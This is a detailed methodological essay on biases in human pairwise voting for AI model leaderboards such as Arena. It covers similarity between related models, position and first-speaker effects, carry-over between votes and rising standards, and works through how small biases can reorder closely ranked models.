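Differing tastes could also produce the multiplier. If voters disagree about a company's style, that disagreement affects votes between its models and other companies' models, but it cancels when voters compare two of its own models. Bakshi and colleagues say that Arena's votes aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from similarity within each comparison, and that topics are too coarse to remove every difference between prompts. They also point out that the main result for versions comes from just 17 pairs.

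Evidence from outside Arena is mixed. In PRISM, where 1,396 people each rated several AI answers on one screen, ratings of two versions of a model were much more strongly correlated (0.50) than ratings of unrelated models (0.14), as the Thurstone explanation requires. MultiPref, which assigned pairs of models at random, gave multipliers of 1.47 for sizes and 1.11 for the same lab, but with only one or two pairs of each kind, neither was clearly above 1.

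Bakshi and colleagues also had four model judges choose from three answers. When a near-copy of one answer replaced an unrelated third answer, it took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, as Debreu's example suggests. The effect fell from 0.10 to 0.03 in log-odds when they compared choices on the same prompt, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Part of the larger effect may therefore arise because related models do well on the same prompts.

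### What better odds and cycles add

Correcting for related models hardly changes the leaderboard. In the 2024 log, the correction moved models by 2.2 Elo points on average and 8 at most, and no two versions or sizes of the same model changed order. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and the correction does not change the odds for those pairs. In the 2025 release, however, a correction based on answer similarity moved some models by up to 21 points.

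The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. Uncorrected scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, 1,000 direct votes between the two versions estimated the win rate with a typical error of 1.5 percentage points. With uncorrected scores, 1,000 votes against other models gave an error of 3.0 points, and the error would still be about 2.5 points with unlimited votes.

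They also tested whether more flexible models could predict votes not used to fit them. Plain Bradley–Terry had an error of about 1,050 millinats (thousandths of a natural-log unit) per vote. Their correction, which adds six parameters, reduced the error by 0.96 millinats per vote on randomly chosen votes from 2024, almost entirely by predicting ties better. When they fitted the correction to 2024 votes and applied it unchanged to the 2025 release, they could not establish any improvement in predicting winners.

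Three more flexible statistical models, one of which can represent cycles, improved on plain Bradley–Terry by at most 0.2 millinats per vote. They predicted less accurately than Bradley–Terry for pairs of AI models that were not compared in the training data. If wide, stable cycles were common on Arena, the model that can represent them should have gained much more. Xing's misfit of 0.0013 bits, about 0.9 millinats per decisive vote, doesn't contradict this, because it includes wrong odds between related AI models as well as any true cycles. A flexible model also has to learn these patterns from noisy votes, so it may gain less than the full misfit.

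The test is much less informative about small cycles. By Xing's approximation, even if every pair of models belonged to a cycle as narrow as X, Y, Z, single scores would do worse by only about half a millinat per decisive vote. Cycles could also run in different directions for different judges and cancel out in the total.

### What would identify memory

Testing whether memory causes a cycle requires looking at individual judges. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* describes a suitable test, in which each person chose 15 times between every pair of five items. The researchers then checked whether each person's choices could come from someone who always has a consistent ranking, though not always the same one. Such a person's choices can be unstable without being intransitive, and the rates at which they choose A over B, B over C and C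 over A never add up to more than 200%.

Who counts as intransitive depends on the test. In their commentary *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected that an earlier brain-imaging study had labelled people using an index not based on a model of choice. They reclassified the participants by two established criteria, the changing-rankings model and weak transitivity. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* points out that neither criterion implies the other. Condorcet's circle passes the first and fails the second, while Si's case of 90%, 90% and 60% does the reverse.

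Even a cycle within one judge wouldn't be enough to show that memory was the cause, because the judge might ask for code one day and poems the next. To separate the causes, the experimenter would have to keep the mix of prompts fixed, let the judge recognise the models, and randomly vary which answers came first and how good they were. A cycle caused by tastes or prompts should look the same in every order, while one caused by short memory should depend on the last outcome and be absent from the judge's first choices, when only the starting tendencies matter.

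This change with experience would be much easier to detect than the cycle itself. In the X, Y, Z example, a person with no experience would choose Z over Y 62% of the time, but in the long run would choose Y slightly more often than Z. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that change would take about 180 choices at each stage, while establishing the narrowest of the three long-run preferences would take more than 13,000.

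## Whether people favour an answer because of where or when it appears

A slot effect occurs within a single comparison, so researchers can measure it without tracking what a judge saw earlier. They only have to show people the same two answers in both orders and count how often people choose the answer in each slot.

Few studies have tested whether people judging AI answers favour one because of where or when it appears. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted votes by side in a contest between AI models playing fictional characters. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) swapped the sides of some pairs in an evaluation of answers in ten Indian languages. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) compared first and second speakers in debates between AI models. Older evidence comes from Microsoft's search engine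 Bing, where *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) asked people to choose between two pages of search results.

| Study | Task | Judgments | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Pick the role-play reply with more social intelligence | 17,676 votes | Not reported | B 43.6%, A 39.2%, the rest ties |
| Watts and colleagues | Pick the better answer to a question | 21,690 pairs, three people each | Each model equally often A and B; a tenth of pairs repeated with sides flipped | No overall lean; over 90% of repeats unchanged |
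| Liu and colleagues | Pick the debater who accuses the real culprit | 369 people, one debate each | Fixed within each of four stories | Right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first, 41% when it spoke second |
| Thomas and colleagues, novices | Pick the better of two search pages, one with a neon green background | 1,000 people | Half saw each order | 32% chose green on the left, 21% on the right |
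| Thomas and colleagues, experienced judges | Pick the better of two search pages | Over 50,000 labels on about 5,000 pairs | Five times in each order | About a 2% gain for the left |

### How strong the lean is

In the role-play contest, the reply in slot B won 52.7% of the decisive votes. If the replies were equally good, being in slot B would be worth about 18 Elo points, whereas a 60–40 split would make it worth 70. B's lead is too large to be chance, even if the three or more votes on each pair are counted as one vote. But Wang and colleagues don't report how they assigned models to sides, so stronger models may have been in slot B more often. If the stronger model won 70% of decisive votes and was in slot B 57% of the time, the same split would appear without any slot effect.

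The search experiments avoid this problem because Thomas and colleagues showed every pair in both orders. Their novices saw two pages that differed only in background colour, one white and one a green that made the text hard to read. They chose the green page 21% of the time when it was on the right and 32% when it was on the left. If everyone else chose the white page, this implies that novices would choose the left of two equally good pages about 57% of the time, an advantage of about 50 Elo points.

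Experienced judges favoured the left page much less. The 2% gain reported for them seems to be a relative figure, like the 51% that Thomas and colleagues give for the green page, and the reported test statistic is consistent with a split of roughly 50.5 to 49.5. That would equal only three or four Elo points. Thomas and colleagues point out that such a small bias hardly matters when two pages are very different, but does matter when the change being tested is small.

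Watts and colleagues saw no particular lean towards either side, and over 90% of verdicts stayed the same when the answers swapped places. The second result alone doesn't rule out a noticeable position effect. If 10% of verdicts changed, all because the judges favoured the same side, that side would win 55% of the time, an advantage of 35 Elo points. The even overall split is therefore better evidence against a lean that most judges share.

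Arena found a lean towards the left-hand answer in its converted chats, but there seems to be no published count of left and right wins in its ordinary battles. Anyone could count these from the votes Arena has released, because they label the two models A and B. With the 1.14 million decisive votes that Bakshi and colleagues used, chance would usually move the left-hand share of wins by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

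### First speakers in debates

The largest effect comes from the debates, in which two AI models argued over who was guilty in a detective story. One accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They took turns to set the scene, argue and rebut, with the same side always speaking first. Participants had to read the turns in order before choosing a side, and earned a 50-cent bonus if they were right.

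Readers chose the first speaker about 61% of the time. In most debates, one side also used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon or extra length, which shifted judgments towards that side by 8.6 percentage points. The difference between speaking orders was even larger among the 72 people who read debates without such tricks. They were right 75% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second.

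This is the opposite of a recency effect. The second speaker also had the last word, so judges who gave most weight to what they had just read would have favoured that side.

However, the experiment can't separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories, because each story was shown in only one order. Liu and colleagues consider the order effect unconfounded because the correct side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, but some stories were much harder than others. Among judges who explained their choices, 72% got the easiest story right, in which the correct side spoke first, and only 29% got the hardest one right.

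If the two stories in which it spoke first were easier, judges would do better on them even without an order effect. A random choice of two stories out of four would pick the two easiest one time in six. The reported p-value below 0.001 doesn't account for this, because it was calculated as if the 369 judgments were independent. Until someone runs each story in both orders, the 22-point difference is only weak evidence of a first-speaker advantage.

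### Why the results differ

A lean towards one side is easier to see when the answers are close in quality. Suppose judges choose the left answer 60% of the time when both answers are equally good. If one answer is good enough to win 95% of the time without a position effect, the same lean splits the votes only 52–48 between left and right, because most judges choose the better answer wherever it appears. Watts and colleagues compared 30 models, ranging from GPT-4o to small ones that sometimes produced gibberish, so many of their pairs probably differed widely in quality. Judges comparing the best models on a leaderboard might show a lean that was not visible in those votes.

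Differences in how evenly matched the results were are unlikely to explain why novice search judges leaned more toward one position than experienced judges did. For a 57–43 lean to shrink to 50.5–49.5, about 98% of judges would have to agree on the winner of a typical pair. Judges of search results disagree far more than that, so the experienced judges probably had a weaker lean to begin with.

Allowing ties can also hide a slot effect, because people who see no difference don't have to pick a side. Suppose 30% of pairs look equal to the judges, and votes on the other pairs split evenly between left and right. If judges must choose, and pick the left-hand answer in 70% of the equal-looking pairs, the left wins 56% of all votes. If they can mark those pairs as ties and always do, the decisive votes split evenly. Wang and colleagues offered two kinds of tie and Watts and colleagues offered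 one, while the debate judges had to name a culprit. Arena's converted chats supply only decisive votes, which may help explain the lean in that data. But those visitors had not asked for a comparison, so they may also have read less carefully.

Judges' time and effort varied enormously across studies. Watts and colleagues' workers took about five minutes per item and recorded a spoken reason for each choice between two answers. Wang and colleagues required written reasons that cited specific strengths and weaknesses. The typical *Copilot Arena* user voted seven seconds after two code completions appeared. The Copilot Arena team took this as a sign that users considered both, but a large minority could have accepted the first one immediately and the median would still be seven seconds.

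Copilot Arena also shows that a preference for a position may have little to do with reading order. It stacks the two completions, and users press Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one. Anyone used to accepting ordinary code suggestions with Tab might choose the top completion out of habit. Others may assume that the better completion comes first. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers using an AI coding assistant, describes a participant who believed that a list of suggestions was ranked, with the closest match to what they wanted at the top. Visitors to Arena may not know that the order of its answers is not a ranking.

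Sequential reading alone doesn't seem to guarantee a large advantage for the first answer, so it may not fully explain the large debate effect. Watts and colleagues' judges worked on smartphones, where two answers of up to 300 words would rarely fit on the screen together. They probably read mostly in sequence too, yet they showed no overall lean.

Length is another possible cause. The role-play replies were only a few sentences long, although judges also read the model's notes on what the characters were thinking, but even the shortest debate took at least a minute to get through. People may tire before the end of a long second answer or forget parts of a long first one, and these two effects would push votes in opposite directions. None of these researchers tested whether the slot effect changes with length.

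### Opposite habits and repeat tests

Judges may be swayed by position even when each side wins half the votes. Some people may settle on the first good answer they read, while others favour the one they read last. If half the judges lean 60–40 to the left and half lean 60–40 to the right, the votes split evenly between the sides. A home-advantage term would then come out at zero and correct nothing, but the two models' scores would still move closer together, exactly as they would if everyone leaned the same way.

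Counting each judge's votes separately could reveal such habits. If judges cast 50 decisive votes each and favoured neither side, the share of each judge's votes going to the left-hand answer would typically differ from 50% by about 7 percentage points. With the opposite habits described above, it would typically differ by about 12 points. This method doesn't work for visitors who vote only once or twice.

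Another way to test for position bias is to show the same judge a pair twice, with the sides swapped the second time. If the verdict changes, the judge may have been following the position, or may have found the choice difficult and picked differently by chance. To tell these apart, researchers also need to repeat some pairs with the sides unchanged, as a control.

Suppose a judge picks a particular answer with probability p_left when it is on the left and p_right when it is on the right. If the judge doesn't remember the first verdict, then, averaged over which side the answer starts on,

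agreement with sides unchanged − agreement with sides swapped = (p_left − p_right)²

If two answers are equally good and a judge picks whichever is in one particular slot 60% of the time, the judge will pick the same answer both times in 52% of repeats that keep the slots the same and 48% of repeats that swap them. A researcher who ran only the swapped repeats would find that 52% of verdicts changed and could mistake this for a large slot effect. But 48% of verdicts would also change in the unswapped control, so almost all of the changes would be due to chance.

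The formula squares the difference, so leanings in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling, and repeat tests can detect habits that an overall count would miss. But squaring also makes small effects much smaller. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the four-point difference in this example would take about 2,450 repeats of each kind. For a 60–40 lean that everyone shared, about 200 ordinary votes on equally good answers would be enough. Judges who remember and repeat their first verdict would shrink the difference further.

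Judges often change their labels by chance. Thomas and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges saw a near-identical copy of a document they had already labelled for the same search topic. Even with no sides to swap, they gave the copy a different label 15% to 24% of the time. Having a different person judge the repeat adds more disagreement. In the role-play contest, two people judging the same pair chose the same label out of four only about 57% of the time.

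Watts and colleagues report no control in which the answers kept their order, but this matters less because chance and position together changed fewer than one verdict in ten. Their figures are less informative about individual habits because each verdict was the majority choice of three people, and two could outvote a third who always picked A.

### Model judges

Some model judges favour one position much more strongly than most of the people in these studies. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had three language models judge Arena battles in both orders. The models picked the first answer 61% to 66% of the time, and 30% to 36% of their decisive verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) found that three other models favoured the second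 answer, one of them choosing it more than 60% of the time. Model judges in *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) also favoured the second answer, agreeing with people 69.3% of the time when the answer people preferred came second and 63.0% when it came first. Yet GPT-4 was over 90% consistent on Watts and colleagues' swapped pairs, much like the human judges. Since models differ even in which position they favour, their results can't replace measurements on people. Wedgwood and colleagues' data include human votes, some of them from Arena, but the researchers reassigned the answers' positions after people had voted, so the even split in those votes doesn't show whether position affected people's choices.

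### An experiment that would settle the question

A site like Arena could answer most of these questions by changing some of its ordinary battles. It would keep assigning models to sides at random, but would also randomly choose which answer to show first and delay the other by several seconds. This would separate the effect of being on the left from the effect of being read first.

Some battles would show two answers that the same model generated separately for the same prompt. Neither side would have better answers on average, so the site could measure voters' preference for one side without relying on the models' ratings. Comparing these battles with ones between unequal models would show how quickly the effect fades as the quality gap grows. The site could also compare short answers with long ones, and give only half the visitors a tie button.

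Regular voters would see some of their earlier prompts and answers again after a few weeks, half with the answers on the same sides and half with them swapped. If voters chose each side equally often overall but changed their preferred answer more often after a swap, some would be favouring one side and others the opposite side. If they changed their preferred answer equally often with and without a swap, and neither side had an overall advantage, any remaining effect of position would have to be small.

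Arena could test for an overall lean by having a model battle itself. About 20,000 decisive votes would be enough to detect a 51–49 split, equivalent to 7 Elo points. That is a small number for Arena, which has already collected more than five million votes.

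## Whether an earlier comparison changes a later vote

Unlike a preference for one side, carry-over from one battle to the next can be detected only by following voters across battles. Chen and colleagues did this with Arena's public log for May 2023 to August 2024. They found that seeing strong models in one battle did not make voters harsher in the next, even though voters became much harsher over the months. They tested only harshness, and there seems to be no published test of whether one battle affects which answer wins the next.

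### The same models, judged again and again

To avoid mistaking a change in a model for a change in the judges, Chen and colleagues used only fixed versions, meaning dated releases such as gpt-4-0613 or models with published weights. They left out 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that a company could attach to a newer model at any time. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

They then estimated how the chance of a "both are bad" vote changed over time:

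chance of "both are bad" = baseline for the pair + β × months since May 2023 + noise

Statisticians call such a baseline a fixed effect. It accounts for everything constant about the two models, such as how good they are, so β depends only on how votes on the same pair changed. Some versions of the equation also include a baseline for each voter, to compare that voter's later votes with their earlier ones.

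To look for carry-over, Chen and colleagues replaced the number of months with the rating of the better model in the voter's previous battle. Voters can't choose which models they see, so this comes close to an experiment that shows strong answers to some people and weak answers to others. The equation also had baselines for the calendar week, the week the voter first appeared and the number of battles they had already judged. The intervals below extend 1.96 standard errors either side of each estimate.

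| Comparison | Change in "both are bad" votes, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One month later, same pair | +1.71 | 1.36 to 2.06 |
| One month later, with a baseline for each voter | +1.90 | 1.65 to 2.15 |
| One month later, same voter on the same pair | +2.30 | 0.97 to 3.63 |
| First recorded votes, arriving one month later | +1.25 | 1.00 to 1.50 |
| Better model in previous battle 100 Elo points stronger | −0.11 | −0.29 to 0.07 |
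| The same, with a baseline for each voter | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.07 |

The previous battle made almost no difference to the next vote across 916,214 votes. Even at the upper end of the first interval, a 300-point rating difference, enough for the stronger model to win 85% of the time, would add only 0.2 percentage points to an average of about 17%. In the analysis with a separate baseline for each voter, votes were slightly milder after a battle between strong models, whereas a contrast effect would make them harsher.

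Chen and colleagues mention no limit on the time between the two battles, so the "previous" battle could have been a minute or several months earlier. If contrast lasts only a few minutes, this average would understate it for people who vote several times in a row.

### Standards that rise over months

The slow change was much larger. Fourteen pairs appeared often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters also became harsher, so new voters can't explain all of the rise.

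Later newcomers also arrived with higher standards than earlier ones. They had no earlier Arena battles on record, so something outside the site must have raised their standards, probably other AI assistants. Some may have been regular visitors using a new network address, but that is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

Harder prompts could have the same effect as harsher judges. The estimate was positive in all 28 versions that Chen and colleagues tried, ranging from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month, and was 1.30 for easy, single-turn English prompts. But the log has no prompt text, so they couldn't compare votes on identical prompts. The nearest substitute, a set of frequently repeated prompts, gave 1.61 points a month, with an interval that included zero. It is also impossible to tell from the votes whether people raised their standards or read more carefully and noticed more mistakes.

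People's choices between two answers changed much less. In 2024, the stronger model won 66.5% of decisive votes, and the estimated trend in that share was 0.00 points a month. The interval around that estimate includes changes of up to 1.9 points in either direction over the 7.4 months of data, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. Choices were less steady in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell 9.4 points below its starting level in the early months, while few people were voting, and then recovered about half of that loss.

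A higher standard need not affect which model people prefer. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the quality of each answer varies around its model's score in a Gumbel distribution (a hump-shaped curve with a longer upper tail). In that case, the quality of the better answer is independent of which model wrote it. A voter who rejects more battles because the better answer isn't good enough therefore removes the same proportion of each model's wins. Any effect on the scores would then come from how the site counts the rejected battles.

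### A reference built from long experience

Chen and colleagues explain the slow change with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson developed from the 1940s onwards. In this theory, people judge something by how far it is above or below a neutral level, which is the average of what they have experienced before. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, give a common version of the formula in which recent experiences count for more:

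new reference = a × latest experience + (1 − a) × old reference

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the reference moves. At a = 1, the reference depends only on the latest experience (a one-step memory), while at small values of a it reflects many experiences.

Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate the formula with a week of encyclopedia sales and *a* set to 0.5. The table adds two other values of *a* and shows how far each day's sales are above or below the reference for someone used to selling three per day.

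| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias sold | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| a = 1 | 0 | +2 | +7 | −8 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 0.5 | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| a = 0.01 | 0 | +2.0 | +9.0 | +0.9 | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.8 |

Selling four encyclopedias after the excellent Wednesday is a severe disappointment at a = 1, but still slightly better than a usual day at a = 0.01.

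The Arena results allow a rough estimate of *a*. In months when the average model on the site was 100 points stronger, "both are bad" votes on the same pair were 7.32 points more common. If the previous battle alone set a voter's standard, a battle between models 100 points stronger should have had a similar effect. The top of the interval, 0.07 points, is about 1% of 7.32, which suggests that *a* is at most about 0.01 per battle.

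With an a of 0.01, a reference would take 69 battles to move halfway to a new level. The average voter in the log cast fewer than four votes, so Arena battles can't have caused most of the rise, which fits newcomers' harsher first votes. The estimate is rough because the models improved almost exactly in step with the calendar, so the figure of 7.32 may include the effects of anything else that changed over those months. Frederick and Loewenstein point out that a reference can depend on what people expect, so news about better AI might raise standards even among people who haven't used it.

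Rising standards are a frame effect, but they work differently from the one in Perepelitsa's short-memory model. In that model, the zero point stays fixed and the last outcome changes the strength of the option that produced it. In Helson's adaptation-level theory, experience moves the zero point for every option. The spread of an option's payoffs also matters in the short-memory model, whereas Helson's zero point depends only on the average of past experiences, according to *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency*.

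The two ideas could combine when people choose an AI assistant by name. If their zero point rises, answers that used to count as small gains become small losses. Raising the zero point by 2 would reverse the earlier preference for a guaranteed payment over a coin flip. In the same way, a steady assistant could lose its lead to an erratic one even though neither had changed. Nobody has tested this prediction.

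Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish a shifting reference from desensitisation, in which people react less strongly to everything, including differences. If Arena's voters had become desensitised, they should have noticed fewer differences between answers, and the stronger model's share of decisive votes should have fallen towards half. That share stayed flat in 2024, which fits a shifting reference better.

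Standards can also drift towards leniency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, and the AI ideas in the second wave scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first. But the score of an unchanged idea written by a human rose by 0.44 points, so the AI ideas had not really improved. Chen and colleagues similarly used unchanged models to measure drift. For each model, they estimated the drift from other models' battles and subtracted it from the model's own "both are bad" votes, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

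### How a reference could affect a choice between two answers

People comparing two answers usually read one before the other, so an outside reference may affect their judgment. *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination* (Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer, 2020) describes an older model by Michels and Helson in which people compare the second item with a mixture of the first item and their reference. In this model, as the first item fades from memory, the reference partly replaces it.

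Suppose the first answer has a weight of 0.8 in this mixture and the reference 0.2. If both answers are worth 7 and the reference is 5, the voter remembers the first as worth 6.6, so the second seems better. If both are worth 3, the voter remembers the first as worth 3.4 and prefers the first. Strong answers in earlier battles would raise the reference and help whichever answer the voter reads first in the next battle.

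Hellström and colleagues tested a broader version of this idea by asking people which of two short time intervals was longer. Mixing trials with different standard lengths shifted people's bias towards the first or second interval, as the model predicted. The effect is probably weaker on Arena, where voters can look back at the first answer.

Balanced placement would protect the ranking here too. In the example, the perceived gap between A and B is 0.8A + 0.2 × reference − B when the voter reads A first, and A − 0.8B − 0.2 × reference when the voter reads B first. The average of the two is 0.9 × (A − B), so the reference cancels out and the gap shrinks by a tenth.

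### What the previous-battle test leaves open

Chen and colleagues tested whether the previous battle affected whether a voter chose "both are bad". They did not test whether it affected the choice between left and right, or between the stronger and weaker model. The stronger model's share of wins stayed flat across calendar months, but this doesn't show whether the previous battle mattered, because the monthly comparison leaves out what each voter had just seen.

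The test also measures a net effect, which could be the sum of two opposite effects. Huang and colleagues found that a judgment of a face can move away from the previous face and towards the previous rating at the same time. For example, a stronger model in the last battle might make the voter 5 percentage points less likely to reject both answers in that battle, and rejecting one pair might make the voter 10 points more likely to reject the next. The stronger model would then lower the chance of rejecting the next pair by 0.5 points. A contrast effect that raised that chance by 0.4 points would leave a net effect of −0.1 points, about what Chen and colleagues measured.

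Even a hidden contrast effect of that size would be only about a twentieth of the effect expected if voters based their standard on the last battle alone. Adding the previous vote to the equation could help separate the two effects, but people who ask one hard question often ask another, so two rejections in a row don't prove that the first influenced the second.

Another problem is that Arena's log derives voter identifiers from network addresses, which people in the same office or household may share. LMSYS likewise treated each address as one user when it looked for unusual voting. If a fifth of the pairs of consecutive votes under one identifier came from different people, the measured carry-over would be four fifths of the true effect, so a large effect would still be visible.

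The test also leaves out everyone who didn't return. If demanding visitors left satisfied after a good answer from a strong model, the people who voted again after battles with strong models would be more lenient than average, which could hide a contrast effect. If weak answers drove demanding visitors away instead, the bias would go the other way. This is less of a concern for the second version of the estimate, because its baseline for each voter removes lasting differences in harshness.

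### Several votes in one chat

Turns within a conversation are a separate case. The 2024 log records the number of turns before each vote but not which answer the voter preferred after each turn, so it can't show whether voters give too much weight to the last turn.

In chats with several votes, an earlier vote can affect both the next answers and the person judging them. In the interface that Arena launched in May 2025, visitors can continue a chat after voting. If one answer wins, the next two models both receive it as part of the conversation (LMArena, 2025). After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model instead receives the earlier answer from its own side. About 70% of votes are the first in their chat, though one chat had 118 votes.

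Including the later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini models did better in later votes when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model. LMArena suggests that these models work better with text from their own family. But the voters in these comparisons had just chosen a Gemini answer, so they may simply like the style. LMArena could separate the two explanations by sometimes carrying forward a randomly chosen answer instead of the winner.

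### A test of repeated side choices

In Perepelitsa's first paper, preference means willingness to repeat a choice, so the closest test on the existing log would be to check whether voters tend to choose the side they chose last time. Statisticians call this a lag-one test because it compares each vote with the one before it.

A researcher would sort each identifier's votes by time and keep consecutive votes that were both decisive. The log has about 1.3 million pairs of consecutive votes, and around 540,000 of them should qualify if decisive votes are spread evenly. The Bradley–Terry formula then needs the home-advantage term, b, and a new term for the voter's previous side:

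log-odds that the left answer wins = left model's score − right model's score + b + c × previous side

The previous side is +1 if the voter last chose left and −1 if right. A positive c means voters tend to repeat a side, and a negative c means they tend to switch. If the site places models at random, the voter's last choice can't predict which side has the better model now.

But c would also be positive if some people tend to choose left and others tend to choose right. If half the voters choose left 60% of the time and the other half choose right 60% of the time, voters will repeat their last side 52% of the time even if earlier votes have no effect on later ones. To account for this, the researcher could shuffle the order of each person's votes many times and check whether the real order contains more repeats than the shuffled ones.

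Shuffling also gives the right benchmark for short sequences. Someone who votes left twice and right once will, on average, repeat a side in a third of consecutive pairs of votes if the order is random. Comparing that person with a benchmark of one half would wrongly suggest a habit of switching. People with only two decisive votes add no information, because reversing the order of two votes never changes the number of repeats.

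The short-memory model predicts that voters are more likely to pick the same side again after a good answer. To test this, the researcher would compare how often voters repeat a side after voting for a highly rated model and after voting for a weak one. This comparison also needs the shuffle, because people with a strong side habit both pick weak models and repeat sides more often.

With 540,000 pairs of votes split evenly between strong and weak models, a test using the usual statistical standards could detect a difference of about 0.4 percentage points. Ben-Artzi and colleagues found a difference of about four points in the laboratory. In practice, the smallest detectable difference would be larger than 0.4 points, because many voters have too few votes to help and the most active 1% cast 22% of the votes on fixed models.

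Splitting the results by the time between votes would help identify the cause. A memory effect should be stronger when votes are minutes apart than when they are a day apart, while a lasting bias toward one side should be the same at any interval. The same split would improve Chen and colleagues' test of harshness.

The 2025 data allow a second test, because LMArena records which chat each vote belongs to and where it falls in the order. After a decisive vote, both new models receive the same earlier answer, so the conversation history gives neither side an advantage. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, the two sides can have different histories, and a side that did slightly better once might do so again even if the voter's memory has no effect. The test should therefore use only votes that follow a decisive one.

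## How far order and memory effects can move a ranking

An order or memory effect may be too small to change any model's rank. That depends on how far apart the scores are, and the scores at the top of Arena's leaderboard are very close. Nobody has measured how these effects change Arena's scores, so the calculations below are illustrations that use invented figures or figures borrowed from other settings.

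### Why small biases matter

In the text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the second-placed model by 7 Elo points, which means winning 51% of the time. Fifth and tenth place were 6 points apart, and the top 15 models were all within 34 points of each other. In Arena's separate software ranking, first and second place were one point apart after more than three million votes.

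The tenth-placed model scored 1,501. A bias of 5 points in its favour would lift it to sixth, and a bias of 18 points would lift it to third. If the leading models were 100 points apart, neither bias would change its rank. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in about 100,000 older Arena votes. The paper is mainly about deliberate manipulation, but it also examined what makes a model's rank easy to move. One of the best predictors was the number of rivals less than 50 points above the model.

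Changing a small share of votes is enough to produce such a bias. If a model faces evenly matched opponents, turning 0.7% of its decisive votes from losses into wins, or 288 out of 40,000, raises its rating by 5 points.

Collecting more votes makes the bias easier to mistake for a real difference. With 1,000 decisive votes, the standard error of a model's score is about 11 points, so a 5-point bias is smaller than the typical random error. With 40,000, the standard error is less than 2 points, and the confidence interval would usually exclude the score the model would have had without the bias.

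### A preference for one side

In *SocialArena*, Wang and colleagues' role-play contest, votes leaned towards slot B. If position caused all of this lean, a model that always had slot B would gain 0.106 in log-odds, or about 18 Elo points.

Showing each model equally often on each side removes almost all of this advantage. For closely matched models, the observed gap would be 99.7% of the true one, so a 7-point lead would shrink by 0.02 points. If the lean instead came from about 5% of voters who always chose B, the lead would shrink to 6.6 points. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, which may exclude some voters who always choose the same side.

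Only a large imbalance could reverse the 7-point lead, such as the leader having the worse side in 60% of its battles while its rival had the better side in 60% of its own. The one-point lead in the software category could be reversed if both figures were just 51.5%. Random placement would almost never produce even that much imbalance over 40,000 votes, but it could still arise if visitors tend to leave without voting when a particular model is on a particular side.

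### A circle of three models

If preferences run in a circle, a model's score depends on which opponents it has faced. In the numerical example built from Perepelitsa's formula, X beats Y 51.3% of the time, Y beats Z 52.4% and Z beats X 51.2%. Blind voters can hardly credit a model for its earlier answers, so there is little reason to expect a circle to arise this way on Arena. But a circle of this size would affect the scores in the same way whatever its cause.

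The table shows least-squares scores, whose differences come closest to the log-odds of the three pairs.

| Pairs compared | Order | First place's lead over second, Elo points | Second place's lead over third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | Y, X, Z | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| No X–Y votes | Y, Z, X | 16.6 | 8.3 |
| No Y–Z votes | Z, X, Y | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| No Z–X votes | X, Y, Z | 9.2 | 16.6 |

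With equal sampling, the three models are within about 5 points of each other. Y comes first, even though it loses to X, because its win over Z is the largest of the three wins. If the site leaves out one pair, any of the three models can come first, depending on which pair is missing. This problem doesn't show up as a poor fit, because scores can match any two of the three results exactly. As Fang and colleagues note, a global ranking requires only that the compared pairs form a connected network, so a site can publish an order without comparing many of its models directly.

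Okahara and colleagues warn that fitting a transitive model to cyclic data distorts the ranking. In this example, the circular part of the log-odds, which no set of scores can represent, is about 11 Elo points on each pair. Direct votes put X 9 points above Y, while the scores from equal sampling put X 2 points below Y. Each model gains 11 points against one rival and loses 11 against the other, so the circular part cancels when all three pairs count equally, but not when one pair is missing.

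One missing pair matters much less on a long leaderboard, where each model's score also depends on many other opponents. With 100 models and every other pair compared equally often, leaving out the X–Y votes would change the gap between X and Y by only about 0.2 points. Missing pairs matter more when a model has been compared with only a few others, or when a site leaves out pairs according to a pattern.

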